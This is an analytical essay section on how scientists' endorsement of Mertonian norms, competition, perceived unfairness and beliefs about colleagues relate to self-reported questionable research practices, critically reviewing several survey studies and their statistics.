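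Veldkamp, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016), in *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?*, found further signs of such loyalties. They randomly assigned scientists from dozens of countries to rate established scientists, early-career scientists or doctoral students. Established scientists who rated their own group gave higher marks for integrity and open-mindedness than those who rated early-career scientists. In another experiment, women rated female scientists higher than male ones on several qualities, including integrity.

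But a difference in groups would have to be very large to resolve the conflict by itself. The NIH gap appeared among both early- and mid-career scientists, so for everyone to be right, scientists outside these groups would have to behave so much worse that they outweighed those in them, and none of these surveys provides evidence of that.

The same experiments show that scientists think well of other scientists in some respects. Veldkamp and colleagues asked 111 American scientists to rate scientists and nine other professions, including lawyers, doctors, judges, bankers and politicians. They told participants to rate what the typical member of each profession was really like, not what he or she should be like. The scientists rated their own profession far above the average of the other nine for objectivity, open-mindedness and integrity, and the gap was larger than in ratings by educated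 non-scientists.

This result is compatible with the NIH result, although it looks like the reverse, because someone can think scientists are more honest than bankers and politicians and still think they fall short of Merton's norms. The scientists in Veldkamp and colleagues' study also rated their profession as more competitive than the others, whereas the non-scientists saw almost no difference. The NIH survey treated competing for funding and recognition as a counter-norm, so a respondent to that survey could have given the typical scientist a poor score without doubting the scientist's honesty.

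## How norms and competition relate to misconduct

Scientists can compete hard for grants and guard new results without being dishonest. To find out about worse conduct, the NIH questionnaire of 2002 also asked respondents which of sixteen kinds of misbehaviour they had engaged in during the previous three years. *Scientists behaving badly* (Martinson, Anderson and De Vries, 2005) reported that 33% of respondents admitted to at least one of the ten most serious behaviours.

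This figure is hard to interpret because some of the questions were vague. S. Gaylen Bradley of Penn State University complained about them in a letter to the American Society for Microbiology's newsletter. An NIH ethics committee raised similar objections in *Ethical Ambiguities* (2006), a guide for discussions among NIH scientists, and pointed out that the researchers had not published the exact questions.

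| Behaviour | Share who admitted it | Problem with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the design, methodology or results of a study under pressure from a funding source | 15.5% | Funders often ask for a better design, which is quite different from asking for other results |
| Overlooking others' use of flawed data or questionable interpretation of data | 12.5% | The "others" could be co-authors or strangers |
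| Circumventing minor requirements for research on human subjects | 7.6% | Researchers and ethics boards may disagree about what is minor |
| Failing to present data that contradict one's own earlier research | 6.0% | Contradictory data sometimes come from a badly run experiment |
| Falsifying or "cooking" data | 0.3% | None |

At most 28% of respondents could have admitted to one or both of the two most common behaviours, so those two could account for most of the 33%. A scientist who added a control group because a funder insisted would have given the same answer as one who altered results to please a funder.

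The NIH committee counted only two of the sixteen behaviours as clear misconduct: falsifying data and using other people's ideas without permission or credit. About ten respondents admitted to falsification. Others may have falsified data and denied it, but ten admissions are too few to show whether falsifiers hold different ideals from other scientists or face more competition. Surveys are more informative about questionable research practices (QRPs) because many more people admit to them.

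### Unfair treatment

*Scientists' perceptions of organizational justice and self-reported misbehaviors* (2006) examined whether scientists who feel unfairly treated behave worse. It distinguished distributive justice (whether people get the rewards they deserve) from procedural justice (whether institutions decide by fair procedures). Scientists who saw violations of either kind reported more misbehaviour.

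A follow-up, *The importance of organizational justice in ensuring research integrity* (2010), used a survey sent to 5,000 randomly chosen biomedical and social science faculty at 50 leading US research universities. Respondents who thought their workplace was fairer reported more "ideal" behaviour and less misbehaviour and misconduct.

People who complain about unfairness often mean that somebody has broken the norm of universalism. A lecturer who loses a promotion to the department head's protégé may decide that she need not follow the rules either. But a lecturer who has already cut corners has a motive to call the system unfair, because that makes his conduct easier to excuse. Either response would produce the association between perceived unfairness and misconduct that the surveys found.

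### Competition

In the 2002 focus groups, Anderson and colleagues asked 51 scientists about their work, ethical rules, careers, and success and failure. They asked nothing about competition, but the participants kept bringing it up. One described luring rivals into mistakes by holding back data for a later paper. Another said that people in small laboratories "omit tiny little details" from their publications so that larger groups cannot overtake them. Several feared that reviewers would reject their grant applications and then use their ideas.

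Competition need not have these effects. It can also support universalism, since an open contest for grants gives unknown scientists a chance they would not have if officials funded their friends. The harm may come from how science distributes rewards. Anderson and colleagues cite economists who compare bioscience to a tournament, in which slightly better performance brings much larger rewards. If two laboratories are a week apart and only the first to finish will be rewarded, leaving a step out of a published method could decide which one gets the next grant.

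The discussions show how competition could lead to bad conduct, but not how often it does. Some of the stories are also based on suspicion. One participant had presented a poster and later saw a nearly identical article, but its authors had submitted it around the time of the presentation, so the similarity could have been a coincidence.

*Normative dissonance in science* used the NIH questionnaire, which covered far more people, and found more counter-norm behaviour in fields that respondents saw as competitive. This is partly true by definition, because the survey counted competing for funding and recognition as a counter-norm.

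Other research avoids this problem by asking about specific conduct. Anderson and colleagues cite a study by David Blumenthal and others, which found that geneticists and other life scientists who saw more competition in their fields were more likely to withhold data or results. They also cite Anderson's earlier work on university departments, in which members who considered their department competitive were more likely to have seen misconduct but endorsed both the norms and the counter-norms less. Competition may therefore weaken people's attachment to any set of principles rather than convert them to the counter-norms. International students in competitive departments, however, endorsed the counter-norms more.

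### Endorsing the norms and cutting corners

If the norms restrain scientists, those who endorse them more strongly should engage in fewer questionable research practices (QRPs). Brooker and Allum report that Gopalakrishna and colleagues found this in a 2022 survey of Dutch academics, and that endorsing the norms was among the strongest predictors of avoiding QRPs.

Brooker and Allum found the same in the International Research Integrity Survey. Respondents reported how often they had engaged in each of eight QRPs over the previous three years, such as reviewing a manuscript carelessly or naming an author who had contributed too little. The analysis combined all the statements about norms into one score. *Why researchers cut corners* used a longer list of QRPs and scored the norms separately. The table gives the standardised coefficients (β) from both studies. A negative number means fewer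 QRPs.

| Predictor | Brooker and Allum | *Why researchers cut corners* |
|---|---|---|
| All norms combined | −0.15 | not used |
| Universalism | not separate | −0.14 |
| Organized skepticism | not separate | −0.15 |
| Communality | not separate | −0.04 |
| Collegial working environment | −0.10 | not used |
| Publication pressure | not separate | +0.12 |
| Funding pressure | not used | −0.01 |

Communality has the weakest association of the three, perhaps because a researcher can refuse to share data and still analyse them honestly. Ignoring contrary evidence, by contrast, is already close to a QRP.

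*Why researchers cut corners* had no usable scale for disinterestedness, the norm that competition seems most likely to strain. The closest substitute is the same survey's questions about motives. Researchers reported more questionable research practices (QRPs) if they cared more about fame, avoiding the appearance of failure, or social and political goals (+0.11), or about citations and frequent publication (+0.07). Those who cared more about the quality and impact of their work reported fewer (−0.11). Wanting a better salary or a promotion had no clear direct association with QRPs. This fits Merton's view that science can tolerate ambition, although a wish for recognition, which he thought science properly rewards, was associated with more QRPs.

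### What a coefficient of −0.15 means

A coefficient of −0.15 is small. In *Why researchers cut corners*, respondents rated each questionable research practice from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"). The average score was 1.48, with a standard deviation of 0.37. A researcher one standard deviation higher on organized skepticism therefore scored about 0.06 points lower on average (0.15 × 0.37). That is equivalent to rating one of the eighteen practices one step lower, for example "never" instead of "rarely".

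If two researchers were alike except that one scored one standard deviation above average in endorsement of the norms and the other one standard deviation below, the first would report fewer QRPs about 58% of the time, assuming the scores followed a bell curve. If endorsement and QRPs were unrelated, the figure would be 50%.

The norms matter even less for frequent questionable research practices (QRPs). About 29% of respondents said they engaged in at least one QRP "often" or "always". For a typical respondent, one standard deviation more organized skepticism would lower that chance to about 27%, while one standard deviation more publication pressure would raise it to about 33%. Norms and pressure look about equally important for the average QRP score, but pressure is more strongly associated with frequent QRPs.

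The association is probably stronger than the measured coefficient of −0.15, because random error in the organized skepticism score would usually weaken the coefficient. The standard correction for this error would change it to about −0.22, which is still modest.

### Where the norms matter more

Brooker and Allum also examined whether the association varied with researchers' circumstances. It was −0.15 for those who knew that their institution had a written statement on research integrity, −0.12 for those who did not know whether it had one, and −0.19 for those who said it had none. Brooker and Allum reverse the last two results in their discussion, but the coefficients are clear. The idea that personal standards matter more where there are no written rules does not fit all three results. People who have never heard of a rule can hardly be following it, so the association should also have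 been stronger among those who did not know than among those who knew of a statement.

Endorsing the norms went with fewer questionable research practices even in more collegial environments, although Brooker and Allum write that it went with slightly more there. The coefficient shrank only from −0.15 to −0.14 where the environment was one standard deviation more collegial. With almost 40,000 respondents, even a difference this small can be statistically significant.

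The differences by career stage are larger and more relevant to competition. The coefficient for a collegial environment was −0.15 for early-career researchers on temporary contracts, −0.12 for early-career researchers on permanent contracts, and −0.06 for late-career researchers on permanent contracts. A collegial environment thus seems to matter most to people who still have to compete for a secure job. However, the question covered conflict and power imbalances as well as publication pressure, so competition may be only part of the reason.

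*Why researchers cut corners* tested whether the norms protect researchers against publication pressure. The coefficient for pressure was 0.12 at average endorsement of universalism and 0.08 at one standard deviation above average. This would be important if it held up, but the interaction was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and was one of ten such interactions in the model. There would be a fair chance of at least one reaching significance even if none were real.

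In Brooker and Allum's data, countries accounted for less than 2% of the variation in questionable research practices (QRPs), and organisations for less than 1%. Brooker and Allum suspect that pressures common to the whole research system are a major cause. The figures are compatible with this but give it little support, because a pressure that is the same everywhere cannot explain why one researcher behaves worse than another. The figures also don't show that local surroundings are unimportant, because Brooker and Allum identified organisations by email address and so counted a ruthless laboratory and a friendly one at the same university as one organisation.

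### Whether the norms restrain people

Brooker and Allum recommend that universities encourage commitment to the norms, but the survey evidence doesn't establish that teaching the norms would reduce QRPs. Each respondent reported both their values and their conduct, and someone who wants to look good will endorse the norms and deny having broken them. If this wish correlated at 0.4 with endorsing the norms and −0.4 with admitting to QRPs, that alone would produce a correlation of −0.16 between endorsement and admissions, even if values had no effect on conduct. *Why researchers cut corners* did not measure this wish and had no independent record of what respondents did.

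The opposite bias is also possible, because a strict researcher may notice and report lapses that a careless one forgets. This would make the norms look less effective than they are.

Conduct may also change values. A psychologist who has left out awkward results for years may come to believe that researchers need not consider all the evidence, because otherwise she would think badly of herself. People in both surveys answered only once, so the results cannot show whether their ideals or their conduct came first.

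*Why researchers cut corners* controlled for personality, career stage, discipline and publication pressure, so the association probably doesn't arise only because conscientious people both endorse the norms and work carefully. Still, knowing what people endorse helps little in predicting what they admit to, which is surprising because some of the questions about values and conduct overlap. For example, Brooker and Allum's survey asked whether researchers should consider all new evidence, and also whether respondents had deliberately failed to cite work that contradicted their own.

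### Whether people copy their colleagues

Scientists' beliefs about their colleagues may matter more than their own ideals. In the thesis *An empirical investigation into the social, psychological, and structural correlates of researcher misbehaviour* (2026), Brooker analysed a survey of 4,646 researchers at eighteen universities in Denmark, Croatia, Britain, Austria and the United States. Each respondent rated how common nine or ten questionable research practices (QRPs), from a list of 25, were in their field's recent publications and in their own. They thought QRPs were much more common in their field than in their own work. The NIH respondents had thought the same about counter-norm behaviour.

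The main analysis compared each researcher's answers about different practices. Suppose a chemist thinks that citing unread papers is common in her field but that stealing ideas is rare. Brooker examined whether she also reports citing unread papers more often than stealing ideas. When a researcher rated one practice one standard deviation more common than another, the odds of reporting a higher level of it in their own work were about five times as high. A generally cynical or candid respondent could not produce this result by giving high ratings throughout.

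But even if researchers did not copy one another, their ratings of their field and of themselves would rise and fall together if they knew which practices were common. About 60% of respondents admitted to citing papers they had not read, while only about 10% admitted to using someone's unpublished idea without credit. The analysis did not adjust for how common each practice was.

Brooker also compared researchers with one another, and those who thought QRPs were more common overall reported engaging in more themselves. This comes closer to testing whether researchers copy others, but candour and cynicism could again explain the association. People also tend to assume that others behave as they do, so researchers who engage in QRPs may overestimate how common they are.

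The survey offers little support for the argument that researchers misbehave to avoid falling behind. Brooker tested whether people who thought questionable research practices (QRPs) were common were more likely to believe that following the rules would harm their careers, and whether those who believed this engaged in more QRPs. The indirect association through this belief was practically zero. A single question about career harm is a crude measure, but people who copy their colleagues may do so mainly because they think common practices are acceptable.

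If researchers are influenced by what they believe their colleagues do, publicising how common questionable research practices are could encourage more of them, and Brooker advises institutions to be careful with such messages. An experiment could test for this influence by giving some randomly chosen researchers accurate figures on how many colleagues share their data, then checking who posts data over the next few years.
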